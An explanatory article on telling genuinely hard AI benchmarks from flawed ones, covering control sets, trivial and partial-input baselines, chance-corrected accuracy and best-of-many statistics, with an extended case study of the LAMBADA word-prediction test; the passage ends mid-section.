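# Telling a Hard Benchmark from a Badly Built One: Control Sets and Trivial Baselines

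## What, besides a weak model, can make a test look hard?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, passages or tasks, and a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question, passage or task is an *item*. The benchmark's makers supply a *gold answer* for most items, the answer that counts as correct, and a grader (often a short program, sometimes another AI model) compares the model's response with it. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A model that gives the gold answer on 120 of 200 items scores 60%.

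Strictly, that 60% describes how one model did on those 200 items under that scoring rule, but people usually want to infer more from it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare benchmarks with intelligence tests, in which an examiner treats a person's results on a set of puzzles as a sign of general cognitive ability. They argue that a score supports a wider claim of that sort only together with further assumptions, and that whoever makes the claim should give some evidence for those assumptions.

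People can read too much into low scores. If a model gets 12% on a reading test, they may conclude that it cannot read carefully. If every model scores low, they may conclude that no current method can do the task, or that none ever will. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict outcomes such as the school grades of 15-year-olds. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Young people's lives may be unpredictable, but the sample may also have been too small, or the survey may have missed whatever mattered.

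Psychologists commonly illustrate the problem with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that people who study language models watch for models that pass without the ability being tested, but mostly overlook models that have the ability and fail for some other reason.

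### How a capable model can score low

A model can do badly on a benchmark meant to test careful reading for several reasons besides the obvious one, that it reads carelessly.

The items may be unusual in some way that has nothing to do with reading. If most of the answers are rare surnames, a model may fail because of the names. Benchmarks pick up such oddities because items that pass a strict selection tend to share more than the selector intended. Items can also be unusual in what they require the model to do. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, using more and less demanding methods. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The less demanding method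 was to check which sentence the model rated as more probable. Scores were lower under the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for the smaller models.

The gold answer may be wrong. A model that answers correctly then loses the point, and such items account for a larger share of a better model's lost points. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks on which leading models had looked mediocre. On a set of 50 condensed matter questions, the physicists corrected the wording or gold answer of 29 and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grader. Their better-known figure, a rise from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to interpret because the reviewers cut that set from 202 questions to 116, so the two scores describe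 different tests. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in later benchmarks that had reused its items and assumed the old answers were correct.

A task may be impossible to solve because a file is missing or the instructions leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Every model scores zero on such a task, so it looks the same as a very hard one. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) could vouch for only 78 of the 125 computer tasks that no model had honestly passed.

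A test can also look hard because its grader requires an answer format that nobody told the model about. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simple example, a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". Such a mismatch can invalidate a whole result. On three physics benchmarks that reuse published exercises, Ansari and colleagues examined 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They blamed the grader or the benchmark for 148 and the model for four.

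Stating the format helps, but some models ignore the instruction, and their scores then depend on how the grading code handles their replies. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied MMAD, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures of industrial parts, such as whether a part is defective. The prompt tells the model to reply with an option's letter, but Pixtral-12B failed to do so on 489 of 1,670 items. The benchmark's own grader matches such a reply to the option with the closest spelling, so "The object is a nail" counts as "Yes". Pixtral scored 65.6% under that rule, but 44.4% when Hasan and Lwowski marked those replies as wrong instead. Neither score is right, because the lenient rule credits answers the model never gave and the strict rule rejects answers it gave in words. An easy remedy for an outside tester is to read the transcripts of failed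 runs, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends.

Finally, the makers may have removed the items that particular models answered correctly, which is called *adversarial filtering*. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the makers delete those 800 and publish the rest. The model now scores close to 0%, though its reading ability hasn't changed. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) describes a word-prediction test whose passages were filtered with simple language models, and it says openly that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design". A low score from the models used for filtering, or from close relatives of them, mostly reflects how the items were chosen.

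### How an incapable model can score high

The opposite error also comes from how people put the items together. A *data artefact* is a property that items have because of how people collected, filtered or graded them, and that changes scores without bearing on the ability being tested. The surplus of rare surnames is an example. An artefact that lets a solver find gold answers without the ability is a *shortcut*.

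Suppose the people writing a multiple-choice test take more care over the right option than the wrong ones, and so make it longer. Anyone who notices can pass without reading the passage. Nobody will spot this in a single item, where a long correct answer seems natural. The pattern shows up only across hundreds of items, and *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that machine learning is good at finding such patterns and human reviewers are not.

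Some shortcuts don't depend on how the items are worded. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. Models trained on that site get the highest scores, and the scores are stable across runs, because the models have memorized the solutions.

### Which check excludes which explanation

A *control set* is a set of items that resemble the benchmark's items but lack the one property that the researchers believe makes the benchmark hard. The texts come from the same source and have the same length, the questions have the same style, and the same grader marks the answers. If a model does well on the control set, general weakness, unfamiliar text and a misunderstood answer format cannot explain its failure on the benchmark, because each would have hurt it on both sets.

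The argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the control set and the benchmark. Researchers can make the two more alike by *statistic matching*, which means selecting control items so that some measured property, such as passage length, has the same distribution in both sets. Even then, a control set doesn't rule out faults that only the benchmark's items have. For example, the people who write the gold answers are also more likely to make mistakes on harder questions. And if the makers filtered only the benchmark against a model, the gap in scores may come from the filtering or from the intended difference between the sets.

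A *trivial baseline* is a solver that plainly lacks the ability being tested. It can guess at random, give the same answer every time or submit nothing. It can also be a *bag-of-words* model, which ignores word order and so treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. Researchers compare its score with the *chance level*, the expected score of a solver that guesses at random by a stated rule. If each question has four options and the solver is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance level is 25%. The rule needs stating because a guess among all English words and a guess among the words of one passage have very different odds of being right.

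A trivial baseline that beats chance shows that the test has a shortcut, while one that stays at chance shows that the particular trick it uses can't explain a high score. Either way, the baseline's score is a floor against which to judge other models. A model that scores 27% on a four-option test has shown almost nothing, since guessing would score about 25%.

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees only part of each item, for example the answer options without the question. Researchers train a new model on these reduced items and test it on others reduced in the same way. If the model succeeds, the visible part contains clues to the answers. If it fails, that rules out only the patterns this model could have found in that part. Feng and colleagues built a data set in which neither half of an item helped predict the answer, but the two together revealed it, so a model that saw only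 one half had to fail.

None of this helps with wrong gold answers or impossible tasks. Someone competent has to check the gold answers by working through the items. For tasks that a program grades, the tester can use two simple tests. In a *reference-solution run*, the tester runs the task author's own solution to see whether the task can be passed. In an *empty-solution run*, the tester submits nothing and checks that the grader rejects it.

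### Four outcomes

When a model scores low on a benchmark, researchers can also run the model on a control set and run a trivial baseline on the benchmark. The results of these two checks can combine in four ways.

| Model on the control set | Trivial baseline on the benchmark | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| High | At chance | Whatever separates the two sets defeats the model. The case that it lacks the ability is at its strongest, provided that the items are solvable and the gold answers correct. |
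| High | Above chance | Whatever separates the two sets still defeats the model, but points are available without the ability. A later model's high score will need a separate explanation. |
| Low | At chance | The model fails the easy items as well. General weakness, unfamiliar text or the answer format explains the low score as well as the missing ability does. |
| Low | Above chance | The low score does not single out the ability, and a high one would not prove it. The benchmark needs repair before anyone cites it. |

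"High" and "above chance" are matters of degree, and small sets make them blurry.

### An invented example

Suppose a reading test has 200 items. Each has a ten-sentence passage and a question with four options, and answering the question requires combining two facts that are far apart in the passage. A control set has another 200 items with the same source, lengths, question style and grader, but a single sentence in each passage contains the whole answer. The chance level on each set is 50 correct answers, or 25%, but someone who guesses on every item will get between 38 and 62 right about 95% of the time.

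A model gets 56 items right on the benchmark (28%) and 172 on the control set (86%), so it can read this kind of passage, understand this kind of question and answer in a form that the grader accepts. A trivial baseline that picks the longest option without looking at the passage gets 53 on the benchmark, which is about chance. Two careful people work through the benchmark and reject the gold answer on 12 items. Even if the model answered all 12 correctly and was marked wrong each time, fixing the grading would raise its score only to 68, or 34%. Unless the makers chose the items using this model or a closely related one, it is fair to conclude that the model has trouble combining distant facts.

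Suppose instead that the longest-option rule gets 90 of the 200 items right (45%), while the model still gets 56. The test then has a large flaw that the model has not exploited. Models don't find every pattern in a test, and one that never trained on these items has had no chance to learn that the longest option is correct unusually often. It may be answering from the passage, as intended, but doing so badly. If it picked the longest option on 51 of the 200 items, about as often as a random guesser would, it was not using the rule.

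Trivial baselines have also outscored language models on real benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a random capitalised word from the passage was the right answer 7.3% of the time, while none of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got beyond 0.1%. τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customers' requests, includes airline bookings that the rules forbid anyone to change, so an agent can pass those tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. High scores need caution too, because a strong partial-input baseline shows that models could score well while ignoring the rest of the item, not that they do ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI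 models can ignore context, but they don't*, found models that mostly took the rest into account.

The flaw in the invented test starts to matter when scores go up. If two newer models each get 100 of the 200 items right, their totals don't distinguish them, but their scores on the 90 items where the longest option is correct and the 110 where it is not can. One model gets 84 of the 90 and 16 of the 110. The second score is worse than guessing, so the model has learned to favor long options. The other model gets half of each group right, 45 of the 90 and 55 of the 110, so the length of the options cannot account for its score.

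## How did the LAMBADA word-prediction test check its own difficulty?

LAMBADA, which Paperno and colleagues published in 2016, came with a control set and several trivial baselines. It tests language models in the original sense of the term, meaning programs that read a text and give each word in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Such a model can often predict a missing word from just the few words before it. Paperno and colleagues wanted passages where that would not work.

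In one LAMBADA passage, a woman tells Gabriel that she would have expected him to find a certain man dry. Gabriel isn't sure, Heather calls the man a great craftsman, and Flannery agrees. The last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," said ___, and the missing word is *Gabriel*. Someone who saw only that sentence could put in any name. In another passage, a woman tells a man that he just has to click the shutter. He throws away his cigarette and takes the ___. The missing word, *camera*, doesn't appear earlier in the passage.

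The passages come from unpublished novels, so knowledge of famous books is little help. Each has four or five sentences of context and a final sentence without its last word, about 75 words in all. Of the 10,022 passages, 5,153 form the test set. A model scores only if its most probable word is exactly the missing one.

### How the makers chose the passages

The makers of LAMBADA first used an automatic filter, mainly to save money. They ran four language models on each candidate passage, one a ready-made neural network and the other three trained by the makers on novels from the same collection. If any of the four gave the true last word a probability of 0.00175 or more, they threw the passage out. This rule was strict, because 0.00175 is about 1 in 570, so a model could rank hundreds of words above the right one and the passage would still be removed.

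People then tested a random sample of the remaining passages. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was right, a second person did the same. If both were right, up to ten more people saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage entered LAMBADA if none of these later people guessed the word.

Of every 100 passages shown to human readers, the first reader eliminated 84 to 86 by failing to guess the missing word. A second reader failed on another 6 or 7, which implies that the second reader repeated the first one's success only a little more than half the time. People who saw only the final sentence then eliminated 3 to 5 more by guessing the word, or about half of those remaining. About one passage in 25 survived, at an average cost of $1.24.

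The two readers who answered each item correctly are also the evidence that the items can be solved. With only two readers, some passages must have got through on lucky guesses. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured how many in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* by giving a new reader 100 LAMBADA passages. The reader got 86 right, compared with 36 out of 100 passages from the control set.

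### The control set and the baselines

For the control set, Paperno and colleagues drew 5,000 passages at random from the test novels. These passages have the same format and length as the LAMBADA passages but were not filtered. The researchers trained language models to predict each next word in the raw text of 2,662 other novels, then tested the models on both sets.

| Solver | LAMBADA | Control set |
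|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
| Memory network | 0% | 8.5% |
| Supervised bag of words | 0% | 3.5% |
| Random word from the vocabulary | 0% | 0% |
| Random word from the passage | 1.6% | 0% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |

The LSTM, a neural network that reads word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, predicted the exact word in 21.9% of the 5,000 control passages, or about 1,100. This rules out a failed training run, unfamiliar prose, or an inability to predict exact words at all as the reason for its zero on LAMBADA. A human reader got only 36% on ordinary passages, so 21.9% is a respectable score.

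The n-gram model predicts a word from the few words directly before it, using counts of short word sequences. It predicted the final word correctly in 19.1% of ordinary passages but only 0.1% of LAMBADA passages, which shows that the filters removed nearly all the passages whose endings can be predicted this way. Because the model cannot use the wider context, a high score on LAMBADA would have meant that the selection had failed.

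The supervised bag of words is a small network that adds up the meanings of all the words in a passage and predicts the last one. Paperno and colleagues trained it on about nine million passages to look for strong biases in the data. Its score of zero shows that the general topic of a LAMBADA passage does not give the answer away, at least to a network trained on ordinary novels. Because its training passages were unfiltered, it could not learn any peculiarities that the filters had created. A network of the same kind trained on LAMBADA passages might have done better.

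Picking a random word from the whole vocabulary gives the chance level, 1 in 60,000. Picking a random word from the passage is right only 1.6% of the time, but that still beats every language model in the table, which suggests that the answer tends to be somewhere in the passage.

### Why a random capitalised word did best

In LAMBADA, 48% of the answers are proper nouns, mostly characters' names, 37% are common nouns and 7.7% are verbs. More than 80% of the answers already occur in the passage. Paperno and colleagues compared this with 5,000 passages from the input pool, which had passed the automatic filter but had not yet gone to human readers, and found that the answer occurred in the passage less than 15% of the time.

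The human steps must have caused most of that difference, because the four models had already filtered the input pool. Chu and colleagues found the answer in the passage for 14.1% of the control set, which was unfiltered, so the automatic step seems to have had little effect on how often the passage contains the answer.

Human readers would favor names because a name fits naturally where a single word is missing with no article before it, and a reader who has followed the conversation knows who is present. Other kinds of words dropped out because they were too easy or too hard. People could guess frequent verbs such as *ask* and adverbs such as *now* from the final sentence alone, while adverbs such as *confidently* were hard to guess even with the whole passage.

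Paperno and colleagues checked by hand that every answer that is a name also appears earlier in its passage, so the capitalised-word rule always has a chance of finding it. The rule can only be right when the answer is a name, which is 48% of the time. It is right 7.3% of the time overall, so it finds about 15% of the answers that are names (7.3 / 48).

The passage about the craftsman shows why the rate isn't higher. It contains ten capitalised words, counting repeats: three names, the word *Polish*, and six capitalised because they are *I* or begin a sentence. A random pick from the ten is right one time in ten, while a solver that recognised names and picked one at random would be right one time in three. If three names per passage were typical, that solver would get about 16% on the whole test without following any of the stories.

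The bias is therefore real, and a slightly better rule could use it to score above 7.3%. But no rule that only picks names can score above 48%, and most passages contain several names to choose from. When Chu and colleagues sorted 100 LAMBADA passages by what a reader needs to solve them, they found nine in which the last sentence clearly calls for a name and the passage mentions only one. Another 19 required only keeping track of who was speaking. Paperno and colleagues argue that having the answer in the passage makes the reasoning easier but still necessary, which seems right for most passages but not for those nine.

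Another model in the 2016 experiments, an n-gram model with a cache, shows how much the repeated words matter. The cache raises the probability of words that have just occurred. On LAMBADA, it improved the median rank of the right word among the model's guesses from 993rd to 87th, while on the control set the median rank slipped from 17th to 18th.

### Two filters but only one control set

An ordinary passage became a LAMBADA passage by getting past the four models and then past the human readers. The control set skipped both stages. The LSTM's fall from 21.9% to zero therefore mixes two effects, and only the human stage selected for passages that need broad context. Call the LSTM's score on passages that passed only the automatic filter *F*. Then

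21.9 − 0 = (21.9 − *F*) + (*F* − 0).

The first bracket is what the LSTM loses because the makers selected against language models, and the second is what it loses because of the human readers' choices. The published results don't provide a value for *F*. Paperno and colleagues could have measured it on the 5,000 passages from the input pool, but they used those only for word statistics and report no model scores on them.

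*F* was probably close to zero. A language model answers with its most probable word. For one of the four filtering models to be right on a passage that survived, the right word would have to be its top choice despite having a probability below 0.00175. The model's probability would then have to be spread over more than 570 words, which almost never happens. Each of the four would therefore have scored about zero on these passages before any human had read them.

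The models in the results table differed from the four used for filtering, but they included another n-gram model and another recurrent network, and they were trained on the same kind of novels. If the LSTM shared most of the filtering models' weaknesses, the automatic filter alone reduced its accuracy to zero, and the human steps could not lower it further. This is why the makers themselves said that standard models were bound to fail.

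The comparison with people is stronger evidence. On passages that had passed only the automatic filter, the first reader guessed the missing word 14 to 16% of the time, well below the 36% on the control set, though the readers were different and the 36% comes from only 100 passages. Removing the passages that models could predict seems to have left ones that were harder for people too. The human steps then selected passages from this harder set that a new reader could solve 86% of the time. LAMBADA passages are therefore easier than ordinary ones for people but harder for the models of 2016, so those models did not fail because the missing words were unpredictable.

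The models may still have failed because LAMBADA's makers chose the passages to make them fail. Models that are less like the four filtering models give better evidence. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) tested several on both LAMBADA and the control set in *Universal Transformers*. The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, works differently from all four filtering models, but scored 19% on the control set and 0% on LAMBADA. This is evidence against the idea that only models similar to the filtering models had trouble. A new variant, which goes over the text repeatedly and decides how many times for each word, scored 32% on the control set and 19% on LAMBADA.

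Dehghani and colleagues also report perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among. The ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 142 on the control set and 7,321 on LAMBADA. The new variant had perplexities of 130 and 142. By this measure, LAMBADA was barely harder for the new variant than ordinary text was, so a better model could overcome most of the difficulty the filters had added.

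### Choosing only from the words in the passage

By then, another method had already raised LAMBADA scores a great deal. Chu and colleagues had noticed that the answer is often in the passage, so they limited their solvers to words from it. For the simpler solvers, they also excluded *stop-words*, very common words such as "the" and "of".

Under these rules, choosing the most frequent word left in the passage was right 11.7% of the time. An LSTM scored 9.2% and an n-gram model 10.7%, both far above the 2016 results but no better than counting words. Chu and colleagues had also changed the training passages, so the new rule may not account for the whole rise. Networks designed for reading comprehension did much better, and the best one scored 49.0% after training on 1.6 million passages that contained their own answers.

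On the control set, the same network scored 9.3%. Its score was bound to be low, because only 14.1% of control passages contain the answer. This reversed the 2016 result, when the LSTM scored 0% on LAMBADA and 21.9% on the control set. A year later, the best model scored five times as high on LAMBADA as on the control set.

A fairer comparison counts only the passages that contain their answer, in both LAMBADA and the control set. Chu and colleagues report these scores for the control set. For LAMBADA, they can be calculated. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2020) reports that 81.7% of the test passages contain their answer. A solver that picks words from the passage can only be right on those passages, so dividing its overall accuracy by 0.817 gives its accuracy on them.

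| Solver, choosing from the passage | LAMBADA, all passages | LAMBADA, answer in passage | Control set, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent word | 11.7% | 14% | 8.1% |
| N-gram model | 10.7% | 13% | 15.6% |
| LSTM | 9.2% | 11% | 16.9% |
| Best reading-comprehension network | 49.0% | 60% | 65.6% |

The best network is now only about six points worse on LAMBADA than on the control set. That gap may overstate the difference in difficulty, because the network's training passages were more like these control passages than like LAMBADA. For this kind of model, passages that people had selected for needing broad context were only slightly harder than control passages in which the answer appeared earlier in the passage. The most-frequent-word rule does better on LAMBADA than on the control set, as one would expect if many answers are the names of main characters.

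The network succeeded mostly on the easier kinds of passage. In the sample of 100 that Chu and colleagues sorted by hand, it solved eight of the nine passages with a single name and 84% of those that required only keeping track of speakers. It solved 38% of those that required working out whom or what an expression referred to, and 21% of those that required outside knowledge. The human reader solved 90% and 88% of these last two groups. The groups are small and overlap, but the differences are large.

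Names continued to affect the results. Cheng and Erk trained a similar network to also recognise which words in a passage refer to the same person or thing. Its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% when the answer was a person's name, but only from 54.2% to 54.9% when the answer was not a name. With fewer names among the answers, the overall gain would have been much smaller.

### How much of the difficulty was format?

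Limiting the answers to words in the passage gives a model information about where LAMBADA's answers happened to appear. Other format changes only give it information the human readers already had, that one word is missing and that this word ends the sentence. A language model given a text that breaks off after "took the" lacks this information. It might continue with "small", which is good English but always wrong because the sentence can't end there.

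In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues found that most of the errors OpenAI's GPT-2 made on LAMBADA were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have been its last word. When they barred the model from answering with stop-words, its score rose from 52.7% to 63.2%, which recovered 22% of the points it had lost. But restricting GPT-2 to words in the passage lowered its score, because about a fifth of the answers don't appear there.

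For GPT-3, OpenAI turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones before each question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the model scored 76.2% on the plain passages with no examples, 77.8% with examples but no blanks, and 86.4% with both. The examples alone added only 1.6 points, while adding the blanks raised the score by another 8.6 points and cut the remaining errors by 39%. At 86.4%, GPT-3 was level with the human reader of Chu and colleagues.

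The fill-in-the-blank format does not help every model. The smallest version of GPT-3 scored 42.7% on the plain passages but 22.0% with blanks and examples. As in Hu and Frank's experiments, a more demanding format made a small model look less capable than it was. Even the largest version scored lower with one example (72.5%) than with none (76.2%).

Scores on LAMBADA depend even on capitalization and punctuation. The official text is in lower case, with punctuation split off from the words, while OpenAI used the text as it appears in the novels. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tried both versions with their model T0. With the same stories and missing words, its score rose from 18.7% on the official text to 27.8% after they added the blank, and to 40.5% after they also switched to OpenAI's version.

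| Model | Change of format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Blank added | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| T0 | Original capitals and punctuation restored | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2 | Stop-words barred | 52.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-3, largest version | Blank added, with examples in both cases | 77.8% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | Blank and examples added | 42.7% | 22.0% |

Telling a capable model that it needs a final word raises its score by about ten points. That was a modest part of GPT-2's losses and a large part of GPT-3's, because GPT-3 made fewer other errors. The capitals and punctuation added another 13 points to T0's score. Scores on the official text and on OpenAI's version are therefore not comparable, though people have often compared them.

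Nobody measured how much the format lowered the 2016 models' scores, but it can't explain most of their failure. In half of the LAMBADA passages, the simple recurrent network ranked more than 7,800 words above the right one. English has only a few hundred stop-words, so excluding them would hardly have helped. The right word's median rank was 324 for the LSTM and 87 for the n-gram model with a cache, so these two might have gained some points. Better models made a much larger difference. GPT-2 scored 52.7% with stop-words still allowed.

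Memorisation could explain the later scores, because the novels from which LAMBADA's passages were taken are often used as training text. Cheng and Erk left BERT and several related models out of their comparison for this reason. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words from the test passages and found matches for 2,209 of the 5,153 passages, or 43%. GPT-3 scored 86.9% on those and 86.0% on the rest, so having seen the text made little difference. Sanh and colleagues suspected that overlap explained part of GPT-3's lead over T0, but the 57% overlap they reported is actually the share of passages without a match. GPT-3's nearly equal scores on the two groups are also evidence against their suspicion.

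Researchers now use LAMBADA mostly to compare small experimental models. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), for example, a modified network scores 33.3% and the unmodified version scores 31.6%. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses OpenAI's version because earlier work found that it separates models by size and amount of training. *Voltic* (2026) also uses OpenAI's version, as one of ten tests of language ability. The control set is not among the ten, so a low LAMBADA score may only reflect general weakness.

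## What score can be earned without any ability?

On LAMBADA, blind guessing was right anywhere from once in 60,000 tries to about once in 14, depending on which words the solver chose from. A tester who wants to know what score can be earned without any ability therefore has to try several ways of guessing.

### Rules for guessing

The simplest rule is to pick among the options with equal probability. With *m* options, each guess has a 1/*m* chance of being right. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this holds even when some gold answers are more common than others. If 90% of the answers are "yes", a coin toss still has a 50% chance of matching each one. When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/*m* over the items. A test with two options on half its items and five on the other half has a chance level of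 35%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, 3.5, would give 29%, which is too low.

If 90% of a benchmark's answers are "yes", a solver that says "yes" every time scores 90%. Always giving the most common answer is called the *majority-class* baseline, and no rule that ignores the items can beat its accuracy on average. Randomly guessing "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, for instance, averages only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

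On a multiple-choice test, the equivalent strategy is to always choose the same position. The invented reading test from the first section has 200 items with four options each. If C is the gold answer on 70 items, a solver that always picks C scores 35%. Even if the makers had placed the answers at random, the most common position would hold the gold answer on about 57 items on average, or 28 to 29%. Makers can remove most of this advantage by placing the gold answer in each position equally often.

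Shuffling the options does not change their lengths. No formula gives the score for always choosing the longest option, so the tester has to run that rule on the items. In the invented test, the rule gave 53 correct answers in one version and 90 in the other.

The last rule is to guess from a restricted pool. If the pool is always the same size, the expected score is the share of items whose answer is in the pool, divided by the pool's size. A pool of 50 words that contains the answer 80% of the time gives 1.6%. A pool of ten that contains it half the time gives 5%, even though it leaves out the answer much more often. In a multiple-choice test, absurd options shrink the pool. A solver that can discard one of four options on half the items, and guesses among the rest, scores 29% on average.

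The floor is the best score any of these rules gets. But a tester who tries 20 rules on the same 200 items and keeps the best will find one that looks good by luck, so it is safer to choose the rule on one half of the items and score it on the other half.

### Correcting a score for guessing

A score of 62% is more impressive with four options than with two. The usual way to put such scores on one scale is *chance-corrected accuracy*,

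(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level. With four options, 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.49. With two, it becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.24. A guesser gets 0 on average, a perfect solver gets 1, and a solver that does worse than guessing gets a negative number.

The formula assumes that a model can answer a share *k* of the items correctly without guessing, and that it guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. Under this assumption, the model that scored 62% with four options could answer about half the items without guessing.

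Real models don't always either know an answer or guess at random. The solver that could discard an absurd option on half the items knew no answers, but its 29% accuracy gives a corrected score of about 0.06. For a model with a firm misconception, the corrected score is too low, because the model picks a particular wrong option more often than a guesser would.

The corrected score also depends on which floor goes into the formula. Two newer models each got 100 of the 200 items right when the longest option was correct on 90 of them. With *c* = 0.25, both have a corrected score of 0.33, and with *c* = 0.45, the score from always choosing the longest option, both have 0.09. The higher floor makes the corrected score measure only a model's lead over that rule. This is reasonable for the model that had learned to favor long options, but unfair to the other, which did equally well whether or not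 the longest option was correct.

### Could a guesser have got this score?

The chance level is an average, and a particular guesser will land above or below it. If a guesser is right with probability *p* on each of *n* items, independently, then the probability of exactly *k* right answers is

C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. This is the binomial distribution. To test whether a model beats chance, add up these probabilities from the model's score to a perfect score. The sum is the probability that a guesser would do at least as well.

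The model in the invented example got 56 of the 200 items right, while a guesser would get 50 on average. The binomial terms from 56 to 200, with *p* = 0.25, add up to about 0.18. Nearly one guesser in five would do at least as well, so a score of 28% on this test is no evidence of ability. The model would have needed 61 right answers, or 30.5%, to bring the probability below the customary 5%.

The more items a test has, the less likely a guesser is to score well above chance. On a test of 1,000 items, fewer than 2% of guessers would reach 28%, and on a test of 10,000, only about 1% would reach even 26%. A model that gets 26% on the longer test is very probably not guessing blindly, but it could just have a slight preference for long options, and its advantage is small whatever the cause.

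### The best of many attempts

This test assumes that the model was run on the benchmark once. In practice, people try many wordings of the prompt, or many models, and report the best score, which is likely to beat chance even if every answer was a guess.

Yauney and Mimno therefore propose comparing the best of *t* attempts with the best of *t* random guessers. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* items right. All *t* guessers get at most *k* right with probability *F*(*k*)^*t*, so the best of them gets exactly *k* right with probability *F*(*k*)^*t* − *F*(*k* − 1)^*t*. The expected best accuracy is then

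(1/*n*) Σ *k* [*F*(*k*)^*t* − *F*(*k* − 1)^*t*],

with the sum running over every possible score from 0 to *n*.

On a test of 100 items with two options each, a single guesser averages 50%, and the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that high. On the invented test, the best of ten guessers would get about 60 of the 200 items right, and the best of 100 about 66. The score of 61 that looked significant earlier is therefore about what the best of ten would get by luck. At least one of ten guessers would reach it more than a third of the time.

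To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, with one, two or four solved examples in the prompt. For each of these 288 combinations, they tried up to 200 different choices of examples and kept the one that scored best. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it scored below the best result expected from the same number of random guessers. Three tasks accounted for 35 of the 56 cases, and eight tasks had none.

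These models were small, and Yauney and Mimno had compressed them to make the setting hard. When they applied the same check to published results for stronger models, fewer results failed. In one study that tried ten prompts per task, 3.3% of the above-chance results on one group of tasks and 6.0% on another failed to beat the stronger baseline. In a study that tried 320 prompt formats, 9.8% failed.

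The stronger baseline can be too strict. Its formula treats the attempts as independent, but two prompts given to the same model often produce the same answers, so the best of 200 similar attempts is likely to score lower by luck than the best of 200 independent guessers. Yauney and Mimno also used both baselines to predict whether the best prompt would beat chance on items held back from the search. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often (82% versus 79%), but it produced many more false positives.

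Readers can't apply either correction unless they know how many attempts there were. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 that used prompts with solved examples, six mentioned trying several prompts. Three of those said they reported the best score, and just one said how many times the test items were used. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another, where the ordinary chance level applies.

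### When the metric moves the floor

Everything so far assumed that the score is accuracy. Other metrics have other floors, and some of them are surprisingly high.

R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and flags the ones it classifies as unsafe. It reports *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged records that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags.

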